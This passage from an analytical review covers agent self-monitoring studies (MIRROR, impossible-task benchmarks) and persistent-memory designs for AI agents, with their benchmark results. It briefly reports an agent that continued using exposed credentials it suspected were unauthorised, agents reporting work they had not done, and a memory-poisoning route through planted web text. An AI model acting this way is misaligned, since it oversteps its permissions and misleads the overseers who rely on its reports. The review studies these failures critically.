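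The third category, control without monitoring, has one doubtful member, DeepSeek R1, which withdrew between 91 and 99 per cent of its answers in the five main sets although nearly all of them were correct. Cacioli accepts that this isn't control without monitoring in the usual sense and suggests that long reasoning made the model cautious about everything. R1 gave no wrong answers in four of those sets, so it had no errors to distinguish from correct answers. The categories are also fragile. Each model saw each item only once, and moving the cut-offs by five points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models.

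In the sixth set, the model could ask for a hint before answering, but doing so halved the credit. Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6 per cent of the time. Cacioli takes this as a sign that a model can judge its answers well afterwards without regulating its work beforehand, but declining the hints may just have been good judgement. A hint that halves the credit is worth taking only when the chance of being right without it is below one half, and Sonnet scored 0.91 on the set. Claude Haiku 4.5, which asked for more hints, scored 0.80.

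### MIRROR and the external router

Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested 16 models from eight developers in a larger attempt to separate knowing from acting. The first stage used 5,000 questions in eight domains, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social reasoning. Wang measured confidence through five channels, each in a fresh conversation. In the first four, respectively, the model could stake between 1 and 10 points on its answer, skip the question for a small guaranteed reward, choose between a harder and an easier question, or call on a tool or a human reviewer. In the fifth, the model answered the question and software counted the hedging words in its reply.

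This stage gave each model a profile of strong and weak domains. A domain generally counted as weak if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. The second stage had 597 tasks, each with two parts from different domains. The model could do each part itself or pass it to a tool or a person. Wang ran the tasks under four conditions. In the first, the model received no information about itself. In the second, it saw its own scores from the first stage, and in the third, it was also told to act on them. In the fourth, an external program, the router, used the scores to decide which parts the model could attempt.

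The main measure is the *confident failure rate*, the share of all weak-domain parts that the model attempted alone and got wrong. The table shows it alongside the results for the work as a whole, which Wang reports for 11 of the models.

| Condition | Confident failure rate | Attempted alone | Solved alone | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 | 89.8% | 32.4% | 10.2% |
| Own scores | 0.605 | 84.7% | 31.0% | 15.3% |
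| Own scores and an instruction | 0.514 | 76.5% | 28.8% | 23.5% |
| External router | 0.143 | 45.7% | 21.0% | 54.3% |

Showing the models their scores did not significantly change confident failures (*p* = 0.90). The instruction helped somewhat, and the router helped far more. Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control rather than monitoring, and that the remedy is "external metacognitive scaffolding".

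The last step of this inference is weaker than it appears from the numbers. A confident failure requires the model to attempt a weak-domain part alone, and the router is designed to prevent those attempts. The rate of confident failures therefore has to fall, even if the model would have got the blocked parts right. A router that blocked everything would have a perfect score. In a separate comparison, where the router blocked every weak-domain part, the rate was zero.

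That comparison also included methods that passed on the same amount of work, 48.4 per cent, but chose it by the model's confidence in each answer. Wang reports that the router beat them easily, which is unsurprising because the measure counts only weak domains and the router makes all its interventions there. Passing on the least confident answers cut confident failures by 49.8 per cent, only slightly more than the cut of about 48.4 per cent expected from choosing at random.

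The table also shows that the share of parts the models solved by themselves fell from 32.4 to 21.0 per cent with the router, a loss of about a third of their correct work. By Wang's count, the models would have got 38.7 per cent of the passed-on parts right. The router did tend to pass on parts that the models were more likely to get wrong, since their accuracy on the parts they still attempted rose from 36 to 46 per cent. But most of the benefit depends on how well the recipient does. If the recipient always succeeds, the whole system solves 75.3 per cent of the parts. When Wang checked 540 parts that had been passed on, the people and tools that received them got only 50.2 per cent right.

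With recipients that good, overall success still rises from 37.3 to 47.5 per cent. Sending a random half of the parts to the same recipients would give roughly 0.5 × 37.3 + 0.5 × 50, or about 44 per cent. So about six of the ten percentage points come from using more accurate recipients, and about four from choosing which parts to hand over. The published comparisons don't include a random router, which would be the natural control for this experiment.

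The size of the headline effect is also uncertain, with reported reductions ranging from 53 to 76 per cent. The abstract gives the largest figure, a 76 per cent reduction in confident failures, which matches the fall from 0.600 to 0.143. A table that compares MIRROR with earlier benchmarks gives 62 per cent, which matches the paper's counts of 562 silent failures per 1,000 tasks without the router and 214 with it. It is also close to the reduction of about 60 per cent in each of the two set-ups where the router ran. A further analysis, which again defines weak domains by the median, gives 53 per cent.

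It is also doubtful that the models had much self-knowledge to act on. One of Wang's main measures of it, the "MIRROR gap", is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and its accuracy when it simply answers. Wang treats the positive gap in all 16 models as evidence of overconfidence, but an absolute difference cannot be negative, and this one does not use the model's confidence. There was little agreement among the five channels on which questions were hard. Among eight models with enough data, the average rank correlation between channels ran from −0.06 to 0.36. On tasks that combined two domains, every model's mean confidence was above 73 per cent and its accuracy was below 54 per cent.

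MIRROR shows that giving a model accurate numbers about itself is not enough, and that the same numbers work better with a rule for using them, which a harness can supply. The experiment leaves open whether the models already knew their weak spots and ignored them.

### Recognising that a task is impossible

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this question in *Agentic Self-Awareness* because they look for signs of recognition in the agent's own record of the run. In their terms, an agent *knows* if it correctly judges whether a task can be done, *acts* if it does what that judgement calls for, and *holds* if, when questioned, it keeps a sound judgement but abandons a mistaken one.

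They took ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, one of command-line work and one of customer service for a shop, and altered copies so that nobody could properly complete them. In one, the agent is told to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Others contain contradictory requirements, or a trap that the agent can discover only after it has started. In each case the right response is to stop and give the correct reason. They also kept the original tasks in the test so that an agent could not do well by refusing everything.

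GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 impossible command-line tasks (84.4 per cent) but responded properly in only 26 (40.6 per cent). The gap isn't entirely a failure to act on what it knew, because a proper response also required the agent to file a formal notice of abandonment itself, state the right reason and invent no results. But agents sometimes notice a problem and don't stop outside benchmarks too. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which an agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

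The requirement that the agent write the notice itself mattered. In one condition the harness was allowed to write it, and valid notices appeared in 53 of the 64 tasks, but the agent wrote none of them. Notices written by the harness may be adequate for a company that only wants the work to stop, just as MIRROR's router may be, but they don't measure the agent's own control.

Chen and colleagues then tried to close the gap without changing the model's weights. A second copy of GPT-5.5 repeatedly proposed edits to the harness, such as new prompts and checks, and the search kept whichever version scored best. When the score counted only impossible tasks, proper responses on the command-line set rose from 45.3 to 93.8 per cent, and the gap between recognition and proper response shrank from 21.9 points to 3.1, but these were the same tasks used to choose the harness. On 32 new impossible tasks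 from the shop, the harness chosen in the same way scored 8, the same as the original. It also completed only 9 of 32 ordinary tasks, down from 19, although it never wrongly declared one of them impossible. A harness chosen for success on both kinds of task scored 10 on the impossible tasks and completed 19 of the ordinary ones, but two extra successes in a single run could easily be luck. None of these harnesses handled any of the 11 new traps, and Chen and colleagues have no full results for new impossible tasks on the command line.

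When asked separately for the probability that each new shop task was feasible, the model reached an AUROC of 0.86 under the first harness and 0.83 under the second, up from 0.63 originally. Its estimates were similarly good under both harnesses, yet it completed about twice as many ordinary tasks under one as under the other. This makes it harder to blame the poor results on ignorance alone. However, the model gave these probabilities outside the runs, so they may not match whatever guided its actions during them.

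To test whether the agent's judgements hold, the researchers used the harnesses chosen for both kinds of task and asked it once, in neutral terms, to reconsider. In the shop, it corrected 57.9 per cent of its wrong judgements and abandoned only 2.5 per cent of its right ones. On the command line, 13.1 per cent of the runs in which it had stopped no longer counted as proper responses after the question, and none of the runs in which it had carried on became proper responses. The researchers applied a stricter standard to the command-line runs after the question than before it, so some of the 13.1 per cent may not be changes of mind. Neither result shows how the agent would respond to a user who kept insisting.

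The harness search therefore closed most of the gap on familiar tasks but hardly any of it on the new tasks that Chen and colleagues could test. They did not train the model itself. Wang cites experiments by Schmied and colleagues in which reinforcement learning partly narrowed a similar gap between knowing and doing, so training may achieve more than prompts and checks have so far.

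## How persistent memory is written, recalled and revised

Persistent memory can carry a false report of success from one session into the next. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. At step *t* the memory holds *M*ₜ and the agent receives an input *x*ₜ. The agent chooses its action *a*ₜ from the input, its goals *g*ₜ, and whatever a read function *R* returns from memory:

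*a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, *R*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ), *g*ₜ)

A second function, *U*, then writes to the memory and tidies it, using the input, the action, the result *o*ₜ and any reward *r*ₜ:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

What the agent reads affects its actions, which affect what *U* writes, so one bad entry can spoil many later steps.

On Monday, the coding agent from the earlier example might write, "The order service fails at night because its time limit is too low." The harness could also keep other things from that session. A log of the commands and their output would be *episodic* memory, a record of events. "The service stores its data in the orders table" is *semantic* memory, a fact stored without the circumstances in which the agent learned it. A script that runs a load test is *procedural* memory. Du's example of procedural memory is Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft and kept its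 working routines as runnable JavaScript. The harness could also keep a lesson from a past failure, such as "passing tests did not mean that the repair would hold."

These kinds of memory go wrong in different ways. An accurate record of Monday's events stays true, but a fact can go out of date, and a script can break when the software it calls changes. An agent can also convert one kind into another. If a user corrects the date format on three separate days, the agent may merge those events into the fact that the user prefers to put the day before the month. Du says that most systems make such conversions only when a developer's rule or a prompt triggers them.

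### What triggers a write, and what it saves

The simplest design saves everything verbatim. This loses nothing and requires no judgement about what to save, but the system must do all the work of finding what matters later. Plain files are nearly as simple. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, a 2026 review of memory systems, traces the CLAUDE.md-style files of modern coding agents to the idea that an agent should manage its own memory. Anthropic's memory tool also uses files, and the model chooses when to write to them.

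*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) describes a harness that warns the agent to save information before it leaves the context window. The window holds fixed instructions, a small block of key facts that the agent can edit, and a queue of recent messages. Outside the window, one database holds every past message and another holds longer texts. When the window is about 70 per cent full, the harness inserts the warning, and the model can call functions to save what it will need. When the window is full, the harness removes a batch of messages, for instance half a window's worth, and puts a summary at the front of the queue. The model can still search for the removed messages, but it has to infer that there may be something to find. MemGPT has since become Letta. According to *Context Cartography* (2026), Letta keeps its core blocks in the window at all times, reorganises stored memory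 in the background, and can track versions of it with git, a tool for recording changes to files.

Mem0, a commercial memory service, extracts memories automatically instead of leaving the agent to decide what to store. In the original design, described in *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), a language model read each new pair of messages, usually one from the user and the agent's reply, along with a summary of the conversation and the ten previous messages. It then extracted short facts, such as that the user is vegetarian, but often ignored what the agent had said. According to Mem0's *Platform* guide to the current version, the service now gives equal weight to facts from the agent, such as that it has booked a flight for 3 March. This helps if the booking went through, but Shapira and colleagues found that agents sometimes report work they have not done. Such a report would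 be stored with the same weight as a statement from the user.

Other designs save lessons instead of facts. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an evaluator decides whether an attempt at a task failed. In a text game set in a house, the evaluator could be a simple rule that stopped the agent after 30 actions, or when it kept repeating an action and getting the same response. After a failure, the model reads the record of the attempt, writes down what it should have done, and sees this note on its next try at the same task. The memory usually holds only the last one to three notes.

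*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) carries lessons over to new tasks. After each task, the model judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the right answer. It extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and gives each a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. The harness adds these items to the bank without checking them against the existing ones.

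The weak point is the model's judgement of whether a task succeeded. If it wrongly judges Monday's repair a success, "raise the time limit when queries are slow" enters the bank as a proven strategy. This could happen often in coding work, since ordinary reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment gave 72 per cent of failed patches at least a 70 per cent chance of being correct. Du points out that a wrong lesson can also prevent its own correction. An agent that notes that a service always rejects a certain setting will stop using it, and so will never see it work. One remedy is to make the model cite the specific events behind each lesson, so that an engineer can at least check them.

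### Finding an entry again

The best-known retrieval method comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which put language-model characters in a simulated town. Each character had a memory stream, a timestamped list of everything it observed. To choose what a character should recall, the harness scored every entry:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

All three weights were 1. Recency was 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the entry, so it halved in just under six game days. The model rated importance from 1 to 10 when it created the entry, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance was the similarity between the entry and the current situation. To measure it, the model turned each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the harness compared the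 lists. The harness rescaled all three quantities to run from 0 to 1, then added as many of the highest-scoring entries to the prompt as would fit. Most retrieval-based memories still use this score, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*.

The characters also reflected on what they had seen. When the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model read the latest 100 entries and wrote three questions about them. It retrieved entries relevant to each question, drew conclusions, listed the entries that supported each one, and added the conclusions to the stream as new entries. One character, Klaus, was asked whom he would spend an hour with. He chose Maria, who shared his interest in research, when he had reflections to draw on, but with only raw observations he chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but barely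 knew.

A search by similarity can miss an entry that explains a problem without resembling it. Searching for why checkout stalls will turn up other complaints about checkout, but perhaps not a note about a database index. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) presents HippoRAG 2, which is designed to search collections of documents and follows links between entries instead. A language model first breaks each passage into triples, such as "checkout – calls – order service". The phrases at either end of a triple become points in a graph, and the relation becomes a line between them. The harness also joins near-synonyms and links each passage to the phrases it contains. When a question arrives, the harness finds the most similar triples and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. The phrases in the remaining triples become starting points for a search of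 the graph.

That search uses *Personalized PageRank*, which is related to the method Google originally used to rank pages. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains that it measures how often a random walk visits each point if the walk regularly restarts from chosen places. For example, suppose the phrases "checkout", "order service", "orders table" and "missing index" are linked in a row. The question matches only "checkout", and at each step the walk has an even chance of jumping back there or following a random link. In the long run it spends 58 per cent of its time at "checkout", 31 per cent at "order service", 9 per cent at "orders table" and 2 per cent at "missing index". Phrases with no path to "checkout" get no share, so a note about the index outranks unconnected notes even if it shares no words with the question. HippoRAG 2 also lets the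 walk restart at passages, favouring those most similar to the question, and returns the passages with the largest shares. The walk can follow only the links that the model extracted, so it cannot reach the index if the model never recorded that the index belongs to the orders table.

Harnesses differ in where they put a retrieved entry in the context window. MemGPT adds search results to the end of the message queue, while ReasoningBank adds its lessons to the system instructions. Bolin describes an order of roles for Codex in which system text ranks above the user's messages. A harness that combined that order with ReasoningBank's placement would give a lesson based on the model's own unchecked verdict more weight than the user's request.

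### When an outdated note outranks its correction

By Friday, the coding agent's memory contains both Monday's explanation and Wednesday's correction. The order service slows down again, and the harness searches for notes on why it fails at night. With the score from *Generative Agents*, the result might look like this:

| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: the service fails at night because its time limit is too low | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
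| Wednesday: the orders table had no index; time limit restored | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Monday's entry ranks above Wednesday's, although it is wrong. The model gave it a high importance rating because there was an outage at the time, whereas Wednesday's entry reads like routine maintenance. Monday's wording is also closer to the search query. If the prompt has room for only one entry, the agent gets the wrong explanation.

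Recalling Monday's entry makes the problem worse, because recency is measured from the last retrieval and the entry's recency is now about 1. If the harness repeats the search, the entry scores 2.7, while the correction stays near 1.9. Nothing in the output reveals the problem. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Storage to Experience* that outdated knowledge often fails without any obvious sign because it still looks relevant.

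Doubling the weight on recency would fix this case, since Monday's entry would score 2.3 and Wednesday's 2.8. But it would also lower the ranking of old entries that are still true, such as a warning from January about the production database.

It is better to record how the two entries are related. When the agent writes Wednesday's entry, the harness looks for earlier entries on the same subject and marks Monday's as superseded, with a pointer to the new one. Later searches leave out superseded entries unless the question is about the past. Wednesday's entry then comes first with its score of 1.9, because Monday's is no longer in the ranking. The agent can still look up Monday's entry to check what it has already tried. *Mem-T* (2026) has a related tool that stores facts with start and end times, so that a system can record when a fact stopped being true.

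Marking works only if the agent detects the conflict. Wednesday's entry is mostly about an index, so a search for related entries may miss a note about a time limit. Even if the search finds the note, the model has to infer that the new explanation replaces the old one.

### Overwriting, keeping both and deleting

Mem0 has changed how it handles conflicting entries. In the original design, the harness fetched the ten stored facts most similar to each new one, and a language model chose whether to add the new fact, update an old one, delete an old one that the new fact contradicted, or do nothing. A variant that stored facts as a graph marked contradicted relations as invalid but kept them. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), the company stopped updating and deleting old facts when storing new ones because overwriting had sometimes erased key information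 and deletion had sometimes removed facts that mattered later. The current version only adds facts. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, it keeps both facts with information about time, and relies on retrieval to rank the current one higher.

This avoids losing history, but the agent has to settle the conflict every time it reads its memory. Mem0 also boosts recently accessed entries, which may help an outdated entry that the agent keeps recalling. In the company's own tests on histories of a million tokens, resolving contradictions was the weakest of ten categories.

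The update tool in *Uni-Mem* (2026) overwrites a record's text but keeps its identifier. This keeps the memory small, but in a system with reflections like those in *Generative Agents*, a conclusion could cite a record whose text has changed since the model drew the conclusion. The consolidation prompt in *DyadMem* (2026) is more restrictive. It lets the model delete an entry only if something explicitly supersedes, corrects or contradicts it, if a new entry absorbs it, or if there is an explicit request to forget it. But the model is given only the stored memories, not the conversations behind them, so it cannot discover that an entry misreports what somebody said.

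Deleting something completely is harder than correcting it. If an employee asks the agent to forget a home address, removing one entry may leave the address in a summary, a reflection and the full message log. Some systems lower the rank of unused entries over time, but the right search can still retrieve them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) argues that a deletion must also remove every copy derived from the original. It also argues that agents should be able to undo decisions based on a bad entry, which requires the agent to record which entries it used for each action. Of the 435 works it surveys, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it and only 27 with any kind of undoing.

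### What summaries lose

Summaries save space by leaving things out, and repeated summaries leave out more each time. Du imagines an agent that handles 50 interactions a day and condenses its history three times in a week. On the first day, someone tells it never to call the production database directly. That instruction may survive the first summary but be gone by the third. If each summary had an 80 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that it survived all three would be about 51 per cent. MemGPT builds each new summary partly from the last one, so the oldest messages are summarised the most times, though the originals remain in its own database.

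A statement that survives can still lose the details a reader needs to judge it. During Monday's session, for example, an engineer writes that the connection pool might be too small, but adds that this is a guess. The agent infers from the slow queries that the time limit is too low. It also reads in a 2023 setup guide that the service allows 20 connections. A summary might reduce this to "The service allows 20 connections. Its connection pool and time limit are too small."

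All three claims now look equally reliable. The summary leaves out the guide's date, so the agent has no reason to check whether the limit of 20 has changed. It also leaves out the engineer's doubt and doesn't show that the explanation about the time limit came from the agent. On Tuesday the agent may think the engineer gave that explanation. If it then draws the same conclusion from the same logs, it may count its own earlier guess as independent confirmation.

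Losing the source can also be dangerous. A web page might contain the sentence "send a copy of every invoice to this address". A verbatim log shows where that sentence came from, but in a summary that reads "copies of invoices go to this address", it looks like company policy. Ding and colleagues warn that an attacker can plant such an entry in one ordinary session and have it take effect long after the session ends.

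A harness can prevent much of this by storing the missing details next to the text. Du recommends recording the time, the source, the task and a confidence level, and trusting what a user said over what the agent inferred. Monday's note would then show that the agent inferred the cause from the logs on Monday and was not sure. It could also point to the original log, so that the agent can reread the evidence before relying on the note. Any later deletion would then have to cover the log as well.

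## What memory adds in controlled tests

Storing, searching and correcting memories takes time and tokens, so developers need to know how much a memory helps an agent. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna with each of five memory systems and with none. The agent's instructions, the questions and the judging stayed the same within each benchmark, so differences in the results should come from the memory. Mozilla funded the work, which was done at Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

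The memories tested included Mem0, Letta, HippoRAG 2 and MilaMem, the team's own prototype. MilaMem keeps each message as written, searches by both wording and meaning, and marks outdated entries as superseded. The simplest, "in-context" memory, puts the conversation history straight into the prompt and drops the oldest part if it does not all fit.

### What the benchmarks ask

Four of the benchmarks test recall of earlier conversations. One question in LoCoMo is when a woman called Caroline went to a support group. In a conversation on 8 May 2023, she says she went the day before, so the answer is 7 May.

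LongMemEval often scatters the evidence over several sessions. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines an example in which a user asks how many fish tanks they have, counting one they set up for a friend's child. The answer is three, but the user mentioned the child's tank only once, in passing, while asking about plants. A DeepSeek model answered two, although its prompt contained every relevant session.

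BEAM uses much longer conversations, and those tested here have about 100,000, 500,000 or 1 million tokens. Besides plain facts, it tests summaries, contradictions and the order of events. For example, a question might ask in what order a user brought up several problems with an app.

STALE concerns facts that have gone out of date without anyone saying so. Suppose a user who lives in Seattle later mentions settling into a new flat in Austin. One kind of STALE question would be whether the user still lives in Seattle. Another would assume the old fact is still true, such as a request for a quick way across Seattle to work. A third would depend on the new situation, such as a request for weekend plans.

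Evo-Memory tests whether an agent gets better at new tasks by remembering old ones. The agent works through a series of competition mathematics problems, advanced science questions or function calls, and receives the correct answer after each.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM 100K | BEAM 1M | STALE | Evo-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
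| None | 0.7 | 6.8 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 10.6 | 80.4 |
| In-context | 93.8 | 51.0 | 50.8 | 29.9 | 69.8 | 81.8 |
| Mem0 | 81.2 | 71.0 | 50.5 | 44.9 | 48.3 | 80.0 |
| Letta | 74.2 | 54.6 | 51.5 | 45.9 | 36.4 | 81.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 89.4 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 80.7 |
| MilaMem | 81.6 | 73.2 | 59.8 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 80.9 |

On the recall benchmarks, agents with any form of memory score at least 14 percentage points higher than agents with none, and usually far more. An agent without memory is a weak baseline, because it has never seen the conversation it is asked about. On LongMemEval, it answered 34 questions correctly, and for 30 of them the correct response was that the information is missing.

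The LoCoMo scoring is also lenient. The judge, a smaller language model, accepts any date within 14 days of the right one and any list with at least one correct item, so it should accept "20 May" for Caroline's visit. Goel and colleagues did not check their judges against human ratings.

The ranking of the memory systems is less certain than the gap between agents with and without memory, since each system ran once in one configuration. MilaMem's lead over HippoRAG 2 on LongMemEval is ten questions out of 500, and the team had developed MilaMem on some of the same benchmarks. HippoRAG 2's lead on BEAM may be partly due to the larger amount of text it retrieves. Each search asked for ten entries, but an entry in Mem0 is a short fact, while in HippoRAG 2 it is a whole conversation session. The agent with HippoRAG 2 therefore used nearly nine times as many tokens per BEAM question as the agent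 with Mem0. Without a capacity-matched control, which would give both agents the same amount of text, it is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from the graph search.

### When the history outgrows the prompt

In-context memory has the best score on LoCoMo but one of the worst on the longest conversations. It fills a fixed token budget with the most recent messages. On BEAM, the agent used between 117,000 and 122,000 tokens per question regardless of the conversation's length, so the budget is probably a little under 120,000. That is enough to hold all of a 100,000-token conversation, but only about the last eighth of a million-token one. If the user mentioned a deadline near the start of the longer conversation, it would be missing from the agent's context.

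The budget may not explain the whole fall. At a million tokens, the prompt still included some of the relevant evidence for 89 per cent of the questions that the team could check, yet the agent got only 30 per cent right overall. Some of those questions needed several pieces of evidence. For others, all the evidence may have been in the prompt but hard to find among 120,000 tokens of other conversation. The results on LongMemEval point to the second problem. In-context memory there supplied relevant evidence for 94 per cent of the questions, but the agent answered only 51 per cent correctly. With Mem0, it answered 71 per cent correctly from fewer than 2,000 tokens.

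Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 12 memory systems in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* and found a similar pattern. On LongBench, a set of questions about long texts, accuracy with the whole text in the prompt fell from 42.6 per cent on the short texts to 19.0 per cent on the medium-length ones. With SimpleMem, which selects what to show the model, accuracy stayed at about 35 per cent.

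Selecting information takes time. For each LongMemEval question, Mem0 took 813 seconds and HippoRAG 2 took 1,533, mostly to store the history, while the in-context memory took less than three. LongMemEval has a separate history for each question, which is the worst case for a system that does its work in advance. In LoCoMo, about 150 questions share each conversation, and Mem0's average time was only 3.2 seconds. An elaborate memory therefore suits an assistant that consults the same store every day better than an agent that reads a history once.

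An agent can answer incorrectly even when its memory system finds relevant evidence. Mem0, HippoRAG 2 and MilaMem all returned relevant evidence for at least 99 per cent of the LongMemEval questions, but the agent got more than a quarter of them wrong.

### Learning from earlier tasks

On Evo-Memory, the agent's best score with memory was only 1.33 points higher than its score without memory. That is 11 more correct answers out of 828, which could easily be chance. With Mem0, the agent did slightly worse than with no memory.

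In Evo-Memory, the agent seems to have hardly used its memory, so the results don't show that stored experience is useless. The agent had tools for storing and recalling, and had to decide when to use them, whereas in the recall tests the harness searched the memory and inserted the results automatically. With the in-context memory, the agent used an average of 1,305 tokens per message, only 76 more than with no memory. A single recall late in a series could have returned thousands of tokens from earlier tasks, so the agent must have stored very little, recalled very little, or both. Goel and colleagues also ran the model with its reasoning switched off, which may have made it less likely to look something up.

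The tasks offered few opportunities for memory to help. The agent learns the correct answer after each competition problem, but that answer rarely helps with the next one. Function calls made up 600 of the 828 tasks, and the agent got 91 per cent of them right without a memory, which left little room for improvement.

Sun and colleagues' deep-search agent, by contrast, answered more questions correctly when its monitor had notes on earlier runs. The harness picked notes that suited the current step, and the notes explained what had gone right or wrong instead of just giving an answer. Reflexion makes transfer easier still, since the agent tries the same task again. Given these differences, the gains in one setting don't contradict the lack of gains in the other. An experiment could help separate the explanations by having the harness insert the most similar past tasks into the Evo-Memory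 prompts, so that the agent does not have to ask for them.

A good recall score may also be a poor guide to performance on tasks where the agent has to change something. Zhou and colleagues tested this with DB-Bench, in which an agent carries out database operations that can depend on earlier ones. Putting the full history in the prompt gave the most exact matches with the expected output (48.2 per cent), but MemoChat, which files conversations by topic, had the highest task success rate (55.4 per cent). The two measures can differ because an agent can word its output differently from the reference and still leave the database in the right state. The comparison did not include an agent without a history, so it doesn't show how much memory contributed to either result.

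### Facts that change

LongMemEval, BEAM and STALE all include questions about updated facts, but a wrong answer can have many causes. Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench to isolate failures in which the agent has the new information but still answers from the old. Each of its 234 scenarios begins as a list of events, such as setting a budget, changing it, or making an exception to a rule. One program replays the list to calculate the right answer. Others calculate the answers a careless reader would give, for example by choosing the value that appears most often. The team keeps scenarios where a careless reader would be wrong, and a language model turns them into dialogue.

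With the entire conversation in its prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9 per cent of the 322 questions correctly and gave the careless reader's answer to 64.0 per cent. The token budget cannot explain the low score, because the shorter scenarios are only about 3,000 tokens long and the longest about 15,000. Existing memory systems did little better. Mem0 scored 17.7 per cent and A-MEM, which links notes to one another, scored 19.9 per cent. In-context memory did much better on STALE, but the two results don't conflict, because the models differ and StateMemBench contains only questions chosen so that shortcuts fail.

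Fan and colleagues' own system, StateMem, reached 36.3 per cent. It breaks each message into facts, marks those that a newer fact replaces, and flags any figure calculated from a replaced value. When answering a question, the model sees only the facts that are still active. Extracting the facts without marking any as replaced gave 17.4 per cent, and adding the marks raised this to 29.8, the largest gain from any single step. This supports marking Monday's note about the time limit as superseded instead of relying on search to rank Wednesday's correction higher. Overall accuracy was slightly higher without the flags on calculated figures, at 37.3 per cent, partly because the system also flagged decisions that still held.

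StateMem has an advantage on this benchmark because it uses much the same logic as the programs that set the traps, and Fan and colleagues treat its margin as an upper bound. On LongMemEval, which they did not design, StateMem scored 65.6 per cent, compared with 59.4 per cent for Mem0 and 66.6 per cent for the full history.

The same study also tested a much simpler method, in which the model writes out each relevant value and its changes in order before answering, with the conversation in its context. The control was a prompt of similar length and cost that asked the model to pick out relevant information but not to trace changes. Across 60 scenarios with Mem0 and the DeepSeek model, accuracy was 28.3 per cent with neither prompt, 56.7 per cent with the control and 71.7 per cent with the tracing prompt. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the extra context and the extra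 step, and a third from tracing the changes.

Goel and colleagues tested memory systems on 100 scenarios in which the user changes one fact and asks the agent to forget another. MilaMem carried out 47 per cent of the deletions and Letta 19 per cent. The other systems carried out none, partly because of how the team had connected them to the agent. Mem0, for example, can delete records, but the agent had no access to that function. No system scored above 3.7 per cent on the edits. Edits are harder because the questions are about facts that depend on the changed one, and an answer that gives both the old and the new version fails.

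The procedure also makes forgetting harder. The experimenters first ask about a fact to confirm that the agent knows it, and the harness saves the question and answer. This adds a new copy of the fact to memory shortly before the user asks the agent to forget it. But an assistant that saves its conversations would do the same in ordinary use, so the test may be fair.

### Preferences recalled but not used

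In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested whether agents recall a user's preferences when asked and whether they apply them unprompted, using the same 1,000 preferences of invented users for both tests. To test recall, an agent might be asked whether the user has any seasonal allergies. In the paired task, it might be asked for a place and a packing list for a spring picnic, with no mention of pollen. The agent passes the task if a judge finds that its reply takes more account of the preference than a reply from the same model without the earlier conversation with the user.

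Of the 16 systems, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the full history in its prompt made the best use of what it remembered. It recalled 99.3 per cent of the preferences users stated outright, but on average it acted on only about two thirds of those it could recall. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, acted on 16.3 per cent with the full history and 54.6 per cent with Mem0. A short list of facts may be easier for a weak model to apply than a long transcript. Systems of all kinds made least use of preferences about health.

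Feng and colleagues then looked at the 722 cases where the agent with Mem0 recalled a preference but did not act on it. They repeated each task with the original conversation about the preference in the prompt. This fixed 30.7 per cent of the cases, where the search had failed to bring up the right material. A plain statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy" fixed another 53.0 per cent. In the remaining 16.2 per cent, the agent ignored even the plain statement.

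In five out of six of the 722 cases, the model needed only a plain statement of the preference. Those cases differ from the ones in MIRROR, where models saw their own scores and attempted their weak subjects anyway. A question about allergies retrieves a stored note about hay fever because the two are similar, but a request for picnic ideas may not. The harness could search for the user's health needs before the model answers any request that involves food, travel or exercise, even if the request doesn't mention them. This would help with the first group, and storing each preference as a plain sentence would help with the second.

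### One system, very different scores

These studies often test the same products and get very different results. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the memory system LightMem scored between 2.0 and 2.7 per cent on LoCoMo, hardly better than no memory. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, one version of LightMem scored 38.9 out of 100 for the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. The measures differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. The settings and the code connecting the memory to the agent are more likely causes.

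Zhou and colleagues show that a single setting can greatly change a system's score. LightMem got its 38.9 when it stored the user's messages word for word, but only 15.6 when it stored summaries. MemOS, another memory system, fell from 40.8 to 5.0 on the same measure when they switched it from quick to detailed extraction, although the detailed setting did slightly better on LongMemEval. Tables that give each system one score, including Goel and colleagues' table, therefore largely compare configurations.

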